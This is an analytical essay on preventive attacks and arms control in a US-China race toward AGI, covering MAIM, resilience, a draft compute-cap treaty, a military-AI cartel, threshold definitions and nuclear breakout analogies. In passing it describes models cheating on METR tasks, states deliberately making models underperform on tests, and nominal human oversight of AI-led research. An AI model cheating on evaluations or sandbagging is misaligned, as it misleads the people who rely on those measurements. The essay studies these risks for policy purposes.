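| The leader's program is also more resilient | 200 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The laggard has also pledged not to attack | 200 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The program is resilient and the pledge is in place, but it still expects subjugation | 1,000 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

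Mueller accordingly advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He doubts that the American government could moderate expectations much even if it tried, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to raise them and attract investment. Mazarr faces the same problem, since his strategy works best if leaders agree with him that progress will be gradual. Writing in early 2026, he reported that Chinese experts did not seem to expect that China would soon be at a profound disadvantage. He also thought that leaders on both sides would see that progress was gradual and be calmed by it, but an alarmed government may act before it sees the evidence.

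### Whether hardening looks like preparation for a sprint

MAIM's defenders have a strong answer. A state planning to race for superintelligence would first want to protect its data centers from sabotage, so dispersing and hardening them is what a rival would expect to see before a sprint. And if states would threaten sabotage anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, pledges of restraint would not remove the danger, and states would have no agreed procedure for handling it.

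Mueller argues that most measures to protect AI give a state little offensive power, and so should not make its rival feel insecure. This is only partly convincing. Reinforcing a data center does not itself help a state attack anyone, but the laggard fears what the state may develop inside. If sabotage is the laggard's only means of preventing that, then protecting the data center makes the laggard less secure.

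The resilience camp's better reply is that harmless AI companies also need protection against criminals, terrorists and foreign governments. If a state hardens its power grid, hospitals and ordinary data centers at the same time, a rival can infer little about its AI plans from the hardening. In the earlier example, seeing a program harden raised the estimate of danger only from 0.2 to 0.22 once 80 percent of harmless programs also hardened. The state would have to harden widely and visibly enough for its rival to know that this was normal.

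Some resilience measures are also easier to reconcile with reassurance than others. Backup copies of models and better cybersecurity protect a program without adding computing power or hiding anything from rivals. Dividing existing chips among more sites also adds no computing power and may reduce efficiency, but building duplicate data centers gives a company spare capacity that it could use in a sprint toward AGI. Concealment is the hardest measure to reconcile with reassurance, because rivals cannot confirm that a hidden data center is harmless.

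Hardening late can also provoke an attack. In the example of waiting a month, the fearful state held off because it could still attack later with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that it sees construction under way that will cut this chance from 0.5 to 0.1 by next month. Attacking a dangerous program then would have an expected loss of 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, more than the loss of 100 from letting the program succeed. Waiting therefore means giving up the option to attack, with an expected loss of 50. Attacking today has an expected loss of 45, so the state attacks before the work is finished.

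Early hardening avoids this. If the same state put the probability of a dangerous program at only 0.1, its expected loss would be 25 from attacking today and 10 from never attacking. The state would therefore let the construction go ahead, even if it ruled out a successful attack later. A government that wants to keep the peace through resilience should start hardening while its rivals still think its program is far from the threshold.

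### If progress is sudden

Mazarr accepts that his assessment could change if a single, profound threshold appeared and forced one side to confront strategic defeat. He says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for such moments, but some of them would soon stop working. A laggard could not catch up by investing more, and it would have the strongest reason to break its pledge just when its rival most needed it to comply. If the laggard's trust in its nuclear deterrent also collapsed, the strike point in the table would fall from 0.50 to 0.10.

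Fearon's argument would hold up better, because it rests mainly on the difficulty of disarming a nuclear power. He says the argument does not depend critically on when AGI or superintelligence arrives, although he thinks shorter timelines could cause more panic. Still, states would need time to add decoys, isolate command systems and adapt their forces. The change Mueller described in the nuclear rivalry took more than a decade. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for AGI however it develops, but protective measures help in a sudden transition only if the state has already taken them.

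Sudden progress would also make MAIM harder to carry out, since a state needs time to move from covert sabotage to more severe measures and see how its rival reacts. If nobody outside the leading program noticed the advance, nothing would prompt a preventive attack. The danger is greater if the laggard expects a jump but does not know when it will come, because it may then attack on weak evidence. The laggard's own defenses matter most in that case. A leader that wants to avoid an attack has reason to accept its rival making its nuclear forces more survivable, even though this limits what the leader could later gain from AGI.

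## The case for agreed limits and visible distinctions

A government has to guess how close its rival is to the threshold whether it threatens sabotage or renounces it. Under two other proposals, rivals would agree on rules that make this guess matter less. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants states to halt AI development long before anyone could be near superintelligence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe would let companies keep developing AI but make its military uses easy to recognize.

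### A limit on the scale of training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. (David Abecassis also wrote the critique of MAIM discussed above.) Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, whoever built it. They therefore want to stop progress toward it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems in the meantime.

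The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform while adjusting a model.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

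Before a training run in the monitored range, a government would report it to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

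Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require states, within 120 days, to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. Each government would submit a register of these chips, listing their locations, quantities and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. States could check suspected violations through challenge inspections modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

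The limit of 16 processors helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer trying to exceed the training cap secretly would have to wait that long or assemble a larger cluster, which other states might discover.

### How a low cap replaces the judgment about who is close

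Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They chose to limit training computation instead because it is easier to define and measure. Since nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, they set the cap below what leading developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap.

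Suppose American analysts believe the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, and Chinese analysts put it at 10²⁹. Without an agreement, a Chinese training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would alarm Washington and seem harmless to Beijing. Under the cap, both governments would call it a violation without having to settle whose estimate was right. The draft's signatories would formally presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. A government would then need to know whether its rival had broken a rule, instead of having to estimate how many months the rival was from success.

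The presumption would often be wrong. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would violate the cap but fall far short of the danger point in both estimates, so an attack on it would still be a false positive. But the developer would have known the rule and could have avoided attack by obeying it. The builders of a cloud service that a rival mistakes for a superintelligence project have no such rule to protect them.

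The margin between the cap and the danger point would also shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would require 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Some advances are more sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The coalition would therefore also ban research on more efficient ways to develop general-purpose AI, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

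The proposal by Scher and colleagues becomes harder to carry out the longer governments wait. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, or about one that can automate much of AI research. In either case, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

### Whether governments would accept the limits and keep to them

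One objection is that governments want the capabilities the agreement would forbid. Whether they would give them up depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be to its owner. Suppose that being the first to build it is worth 100 to a government that keeps control of it, that losing control is a loss of 1,000, and that complying is worth 0. If the government puts the probability of losing control at 10 percent, cheating has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so it complies. If it puts the probability at 5 percent, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it would like the limits to bind only its rival.

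A government that expects its rival to cheat may race even if it thinks the race is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and they expect that leaders who understood this risk would support a halt. They concede that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to support one. They therefore propose a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

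A second worry is secret AI development. Governments would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, spies and whistleblowers. They could also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also do not claim that their measures would catch every covert project. They foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk that someone was secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

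The agreement also needs enforcement. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, but states could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. The draft includes a dispute-resolution process intended to minimize these "Protective Actions." Scher and colleagues also see an advantage in concentrating chips in declared facilities, because other states could more easily disable the chips if their owner kept violating the agreement. This is the opposite of Mazarr's advice to make AI infrastructure more resilient.

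The agreement would therefore keep the threat of sabotage as a last resort. Compared with MAIM, it would give states a written limit, inspectors to check compliance and a procedure to follow before anyone attacked, but no better means of attack. If RAND's critics are right that neither the United States nor China could stop the other's AI program by force, violations would be hard to punish. Because existing chips would remain in use, a state that openly left the agreement might also advance too quickly for others to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make that advance take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly because it was more politically realistic.

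The agreement would also require enforcement against weaker countries, though this would be easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The coalition would therefore deny AI chips to countries that stayed outside and press them to join. So even if the agreement made the United States and China less likely to attack each other, it could give them a shared reason to act against other countries.

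### Why states may refuse the inspectors

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Technologies in this zone have civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to examine them closely. These technologies are also deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination reveals many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

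A technology with only one of these properties is easier to manage. Civilian ships and aircraft are common, but inspectors can usually distinguish them from military ones without studying their inner workings. Nuclear technology has both peaceful and military uses, but its applications are few, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power station learns little about the country's tanks or missiles. By contrast, an inspector checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner plans to use it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are fundamentally flawed, because states would rather compete than reveal so much.

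The MIRI draft would require much of this access, since the agency's staff would review all the code and data for a monitored run. It includes some protections. The agency would log its staff's access to data, inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and training below 10²² FLOP would remain private. But an army that wanted to train a larger model on classified material would need the approval of its main adversary's inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think such obstacles would remain whatever the political climate. Scher and colleagues are in effect betting that leaders who feared extinction would accept them.

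### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian technology instead of trying to limit AI itself. They think AI will otherwise blur the difference. A warship that needs no crew can look like a cargo vessel, and an army could quickly convert agricultural drones for reconnaissance or attack.

Governments can influence how distinct two technologies are. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while civilian agencies kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground to carry heavier payloads. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither was meant to help arms control inspectors.

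For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military systems. Its members might have to

- embed a cryptographic watermark in military AI
- run it on special chips or develop it on isolated networks
- design it so that people could follow and audit its decisions
- submit to regular audits.

Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to obtain advanced military AI from its members. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and require safeguards from their customers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the leading powers would benefit because visible weapons can deter a rival in peacetime, and because states must be able to recognize particular weapons to limit them later.

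Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Some buyers pay more for certified products, such as wood from sustainably managed forests. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also make compliance cheaper, as they do for the diamond trade by providing customs checks. But an AI developer that expected a decisive lead might value that lead more than government contracts.

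### When the feared system is a company's general-purpose model

A watermark on military AI shows what a system is for, but a government considering a preventive attack cares more about what its rival's best model can do or will soon be able to do. A company using AI to build more capable AI may be doing formally civilian work until it succeeds. Its systems would lack the watermark whether it was months or decades from superintelligence, so the absence would not change a rival's estimate of the danger.

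The cartel might still prevent some mistakes. If China ran its military AI on visibly separate hardware, American analysts would have less reason to suspect that every large commercial data center was hiding a weapons program. But they would also need to know that the Chinese armed forces were not using unmarked systems. Auditing the marked systems would not show whether they were, and inspecting commercial data centers would return states to the dead zone.

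Vaynman and Volpe also say that a cartel could work only if no state can keep an advantage secret for long or gain too much by cheating. In particular, the first state to reach AGI must not acquire the means to eliminate its adversaries. They expect these conditions to hold because they think the leading powers will reach major milestones at about the same time and companies will publicize their breakthroughs. If they are right, there is little reason for a preventive attack in the first place. But a government that thinks the first state with AGI will dominate the rest would have little reason to trust the cartel.

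The distinction between data centers that train new models and those that only run existing ones would be more useful for preventing mistaken attacks. To make this difference visible, the MIRI agreement calls for states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by establishing whether the chips are training models or only running them.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

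The two governments have adopted neither proposal, but they have begun to talk about AI. American and Chinese officials discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems vastly better than people.

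On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying it should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

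The presidents met on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterward that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The leaders discussed AI within the promised time, but as of 21 November, press reports did not show that officials had held a separate session of the dialogue or that either side had raised the subject of attacks on AI projects.

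The agreement on human involvement would not rule out such attacks, since a president could order a strike on a data center and still comply with it. The incident channel may be more useful, because a government could use it to explain that a malfunctioning AI system, not its armed forces, had caused a cyberattack. It is unclear whether "serious incidents" would also include suspected sabotage. Exchanging test methods could be a first step toward the transparency that Scher and colleagues want, but sharing a method does not oblige either country to share its results.

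A cap on training seems unlikely. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over China's objections. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described American technological leadership as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

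## Whether rivals can agree where the threshold lies

A government could prove to a rival that its AI program is far from what it considers the threshold and still fail to reassure the rival, which may put the threshold somewhere else. Suppose states A and B both judge A's program by the share of its AI research that AI systems lead. A thinks the danger begins when that share reaches 80 percent. B thinks it begins at 25 percent, because it expects progress beyond that point to become too fast to stop. B assigns a probability of 0.7 to the share being 10 percent, 0.2 to 30 percent and 0.1 to 90 percent. To reassure B, A lets inspectors confirm that the share is 30 percent. The inspection raises B's probability that A has passed B's threshold from 0.3 to 1.

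| Where the threshold lies | Probability of a dangerous program before the inspection | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent (A's view) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 25 percent (B's view) | 0.3 | 1 |

With the decision model's starting values, B attacks when this probability is above 0.4, so it would have held back before the inspection but attacks afterward. The two governments agree on the inspectors' figure, but A expected it to reassure B because A was measuring the distance to A's own threshold.

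A could have asked B in advance where it placed the threshold, and cut back its automated research before inviting inspectors in. But B has a reason to name a lower threshold than the one it believes in, since this would make A slow down, and A has a reason to argue for a higher one. Fearon's problem of private information therefore applies to each side's beliefs about the threshold as well as to the state of A's program.

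### Four candidates

States could try to agree on a general definition of AGI, a score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems), an amount of computing power, or an activity such as intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human help.

| Candidate | What a rival can observe | How a state could game it | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Nothing, until someone chooses tests for it | Prefer whichever definition suits it | Probably too late, since people may agree only once the system exists |
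| Benchmark score | Published results or a joint test | Perform badly on purpose, or hold back the best model | Unpredictably, since scores can jump within months |
| Computing power | Chip sales, construction and energy use | Use data centers abroad, or get more from each chip | Early if the limit is low |
| Intelligence recursion | Little from outside; inside, records of who directs the research | Keep people in charge in name only | Days or years ahead, depending on how fast recursion works |

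### Why "AGI" is a poor trigger

The essays in the volume by Kreps and colleagues define AGI in very different ways, because the editors let each author choose a definition. Sarah Kreps defines it as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across several cognitive domains, and she assumes that it is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage doubts that the term is useful, but he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this would satisfy almost any reasonable definition of AGI that leaves out robotics. Fearon includes anything computers do that until recently only people could do, so some existing systems already qualify. He chose this broad definition so that his argument would hold under all the others. None of these definitions was written for a treaty, but a government could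 choose among them and honestly report that its program had passed the threshold, was about a year away or was a generation away.

Even definitions that sound alike can differ in practice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research center CNAS, describes AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), about a game on the geopolitics of AGI, requires human-equivalent ability in most, if not all, domains. A system will meet both standards at about the same time if AI improves evenly, but if progress is as uneven as Mazarr expects, it could meet the first years before the second.

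How officials define AGI also affects what they want to do. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, participants advised the American government on how to respond after someone had developed an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Two rival governments would start with less in common than these participants, who were all advising the same one.

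Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be a useless trigger. A threat deters by making some actions look riskier than others. If a developer cannot tell which of its next projects would count as AGI, the threat gives it no reason to choose one over another.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark replaces the argument about definitions with a number, but the number depends on how testers run the test. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training on them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the test to a model and manages its memory and tools. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the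 model's context. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. A treaty that set the threshold at 80 percent would need to specify the harness, or one government could declare the threshold crossed while the other denied it.

Agreeing on the score would not settle whether the model was AGI. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, meaning the model could score little higher. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, disputed that Astra was AGI.

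METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tries to measure something closer to practical ability. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the assigned work but may have shown an ability that worries a rival more. If two governments had put the threshold at 40 hours, one working week, the scoring choice would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

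A threatened state also has a reason to want its model to score low on tests, because a low score would make the state look harmless. It could train the model to fail certain tasks or submit an older model. Companies normally want high scores because they attract customers and investors. In Astra's case, a threatened state would report 62.7 percent, while a suspicious rival would cite 99.9 percent.

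A low score also doesn't guarantee that the threshold is far off. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the foundation released the test in March 2026. A government that took this as proof of a long wait would have had to revise its view within six months.

### Computing power

Computing power is easier to count. Brundage notes that companies and countries can already make informed estimates of how much their competitors have, because a few firms make the best chips and large data centers are hard to miss. But he says even an exact count would not be enough, because one country may control a data center located in another, the same chips can do very different work, and better algorithms get more from a given number of chips.

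MIRI's draft treaty addresses the last problem by setting a low cap on computing power and banning research into more efficient algorithms. The low cap also gives an early warning. But governments could agree fairly easily on how to measure computing power and still refuse so strict a limit. A higher limit would be more acceptable, but they would then have to agree on how much computing power is dangerous.

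### When AI does the research

Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion, in which machines take over AI research, as the red line whose crossing would provoke sabotage. Today's research, in which AI assists people, does not cross it. One advantage of defining the threshold by an activity is that a developer should know whether it has handed its research over to machines, but before training a model, it may not know what the model will be able to do.

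Agreeing on a threshold is difficult because there is a wide range between assistance and autonomy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

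A rival could use the first finding to argue that recursion was well under way, and Anthropic could use the second to argue that it was not. Both findings can be true, since Claude may be leading the easier projects, or its experiments may have to wait for the same scarce computers as everyone else's. But they support different thresholds. A government worried about humans losing control may look at the share of work that AI leads. If it worries about being left behind, the pace of progress matters more, since a rival could automate most of its research without pulling ahead any faster.

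A laboratory could also easily comply in name only with a red line at full autonomy. It could require an employee to approve each experiment, then send that person a thousand requests a day. Inspectors would have to judge whether the employee was making real decisions, which is harder than finding out whether an employee was present.

Researchers disagree about how much warning such a line would give. Abecassis, who calls MAIM's red lines unclear and unmonitorable in a critique for MIRI, argues that recursion could take only days to weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If this proves too optimistic, they say, transparency between states could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line, such as AI leading half of all research, would allow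 more time to respond, but "half" is harder to measure than "all", and a company might cross the line through ordinary business.

### Whether a red line can be vague

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threshold has to be exact. They cite the threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, and the law, which often uses deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still restrains people. Tax law relies much more on precise rules, and they consider it particularly fragile, presumably because people can exploit gaps between the rules. States could start with a vague threshold, which has no such gaps, and clarify it through continuing talks about how they would respond to particular developments.

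This is a fair argument against demanding perfect precision, but both comparisons are incomplete. A court hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable, and its past decisions guide everyone else, whereas under MAIM the government that feels threatened both makes the judgment and carries out the attack. In the cyber case, a state loses little by staying well clear of the uncertain line, since it only has to leave American power grids alone, but doing the same with AI means giving up research that the state considers valuable and that may be safe.

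Suppose B will sabotage A's program once AI leads a certain share of the research, and A knows only that this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. If A stops at 50 percent, it has an even chance of being attacked. To reduce the risk to 5 percent, it must stop at 32. B may like this, since a cautious A stops far sooner than it would under a published limit of 50. But A can never show that it has complied, because it does not know what the limit is. If A is already at 50 percent when it learns of the threat, it faces a large risk even if it goes no further, and it may decide to protect its program instead of cutting back.

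Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action in extreme cases, but only to enforce safety and security standards that everyone knows in advance, with clearly specified triggers for each response. The owner of a facility could then avoid an attack by following the standards. He distinguishes this from the preemptive strikes he fears, which might hit the same facilities but arise partly because such standards are missing.

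A vague threshold works better for warning a reckless state than for reassuring a careful one. A government could do both by publishing a level below which it would not attack and staying vague about what it would do above it. This would reassure a state whose program was below that level, provided the state believed the promise.

### Whether a slow approach is more dangerous

If the threshold stays unclear, the length of time states spend near it matters. Kreps sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger. Kreps's argument starts from Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because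 much of the progress lies in data and code that companies keep private.

Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly, provided rivals can follow the progress. She assumes that governments would see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of ability, though not the full design of each system. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine before leaders acted. She acknowledges that a state that is open while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, so she suggests that transparency could grow in small steps.

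The volume's editors set Brundage's essay against Kreps's, though Brundage does not answer Kreps by name. He thinks speed is the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners. He notes that outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier developers sometimes held models back for many months. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build up military contacts. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and a state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

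Whether Kreps or Brundage is right depends on how much a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period and how much it would raise the risk in each month. Suppose the period lasts 15 years and the chance of a mistaken attack is 0.1 percent a month. The total risk is then about 16 percent. If a faster race shortened the period to two years but raised the monthly risk to 0.5 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent, and Kreps would be right. If the monthly risk rose to 1 percent, the total would be about 21 percent, and Brundage would be right. In this example, the faster race lowers the total risk only if it multiplies the monthly risk by less than about 7.5. Nobody knows the real figures, and this calculation leaves out the accidents and misuse that also worry Brundage.

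The results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol weaken one part of Kreps's argument. Both had published evaluations, which provided much of the openness she assumes, but the evaluations still allowed opposite conclusions. Faster progress would also give governments less time to agree on how to interpret them. Her stronger point is that slowing down does not by itself make anyone's intentions clearer. Brundage's proposal for common standards, with ways to verify compliance, partly addresses that problem and would be useful whether progress is fast or slow.

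### How Chinese sources describe the danger

Much of the writing on thresholds is American, and the Chinese government might not be watching for the same event. Mazarr says that most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. On this account, Chinese experts also see long-term advantages in open-source models, which anyone can adapt, even if they are less powerful. This is a secondhand summary, and Chinese leaders may think differently in private. An American opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, similarly argues that Chinese companies seldom compete to have the best model and aim instead for quantity, low prices and speed.

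An essay published by CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls AI a foundational technology and says that no major power wants to fall behind. It singles out risks that cross borders, including AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation, and argues that China and the United States should discuss AI safety at a high level. President Xi's call in November for keeping AI under human control fits this concern with shared risks. Neither statement says which American program China would find intolerable.

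If these sources reflect what Chinese leaders believe, Beijing may care more about who supplies AI to the rest of the world than about how close an American model is to human-level ability. Evidence that the model is far from that level might then do little to reassure Beijing, but Beijing would also be less likely to see a high benchmark score as a reason to attack. The greater risk might be that American officials who take the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" literally could read an ordinary Chinese program as a bid for dominance.

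The Cipher Brief article argues that no single threshold confers a decisive advantage. Even if that is true, governments may need an agreed line. The risk of a car accident rises smoothly with the driver's blood alcohol level, but the law sets a limit so that drivers and police know what to expect.

### What would settle the question

Governments have done little of the work needed to agree on a threshold. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed what warning signs might mark a shift to more general and autonomous systems. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed partly to study how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect players' willingness to take preventive action. RAND presents its findings from early plays as initial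 observations and hypotheses, so the game has not yet shown how those beliefs affect the decision to attack.

A more direct test would be to give officials in both countries the same descriptions of, say, 20 imaginary programs and ask them separately which ones they would find intolerable. If their answers matched, they would have a working threshold without having to define AGI. Each side might still exaggerate its fears to restrain the other. Applying every answer to both countries' programs would discourage this, particularly if their best models are only two to three months apart, as the Cipher Brief article claims. A limit low enough to stop the leading country would soon stop the other country too.

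The two governments could also settle disputes about measurement before any result is at stake. They could agree on a test harness and a rule for handling cheating, then run the test together on public models. This would prevent a quarrel over whether a given result should count as 62.7 or 99.9 percent, though it would not show what either side was hiding.

For recursion, there is not yet evidence to show whether handing research to AI makes progress much faster. To provide it, several developers would have to publish the share of their research that AI leads and the pace of their progress, using the same definitions and outside raters. If AI's share kept rising while the pace barely changed, B's threshold of 25 percent would look too low for a government that fears being left behind. If the pace jumped soon after AI took over a quarter of the work, A's threshold of 80 percent would look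 much too high.

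## Whether breakout time can measure distance from the threshold

Even if two governments agreed on a threshold, each would still want to know how soon the other could reach it. For nuclear programs, arms control specialists estimate breakout time, which is how long a program working at full speed would need to get from its present state to the threshold. The threshold is usually enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time became a central measure in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. A comparable figure for AI would let a state make a claim its rival could check, such as that it was at least a year from the threshold.

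### How uranium becomes a number of months

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs at a concentration of about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA safeguards official, estimates that one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. When he wrote, shortly before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, the latest model of which could do 1 SWU a year. At that rate, Iran would have needed 5,000 / 9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months, to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb.

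A stockpile of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time, because some of the enrichment is already done. Iran held several tons of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent, which Heinonen calculated would cut its breakout time to three months. Uranium enriched to 20 percent saves much more time. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade.

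American negotiators had instructions to seek a deal that would keep Iran's breakout time at one year for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, to no more than 3.67 percent, and to a stockpile of 300 kilograms. At 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year each, those centrifuges would need almost exactly a year to make the material for one bomb. According to a Washington Institute analysis, Tehran credited each centrifuge with only 0.66 SWU, which would make the breakout time about 18 months. The two sides could sign despite this disagreement because the deal limited centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors could count.

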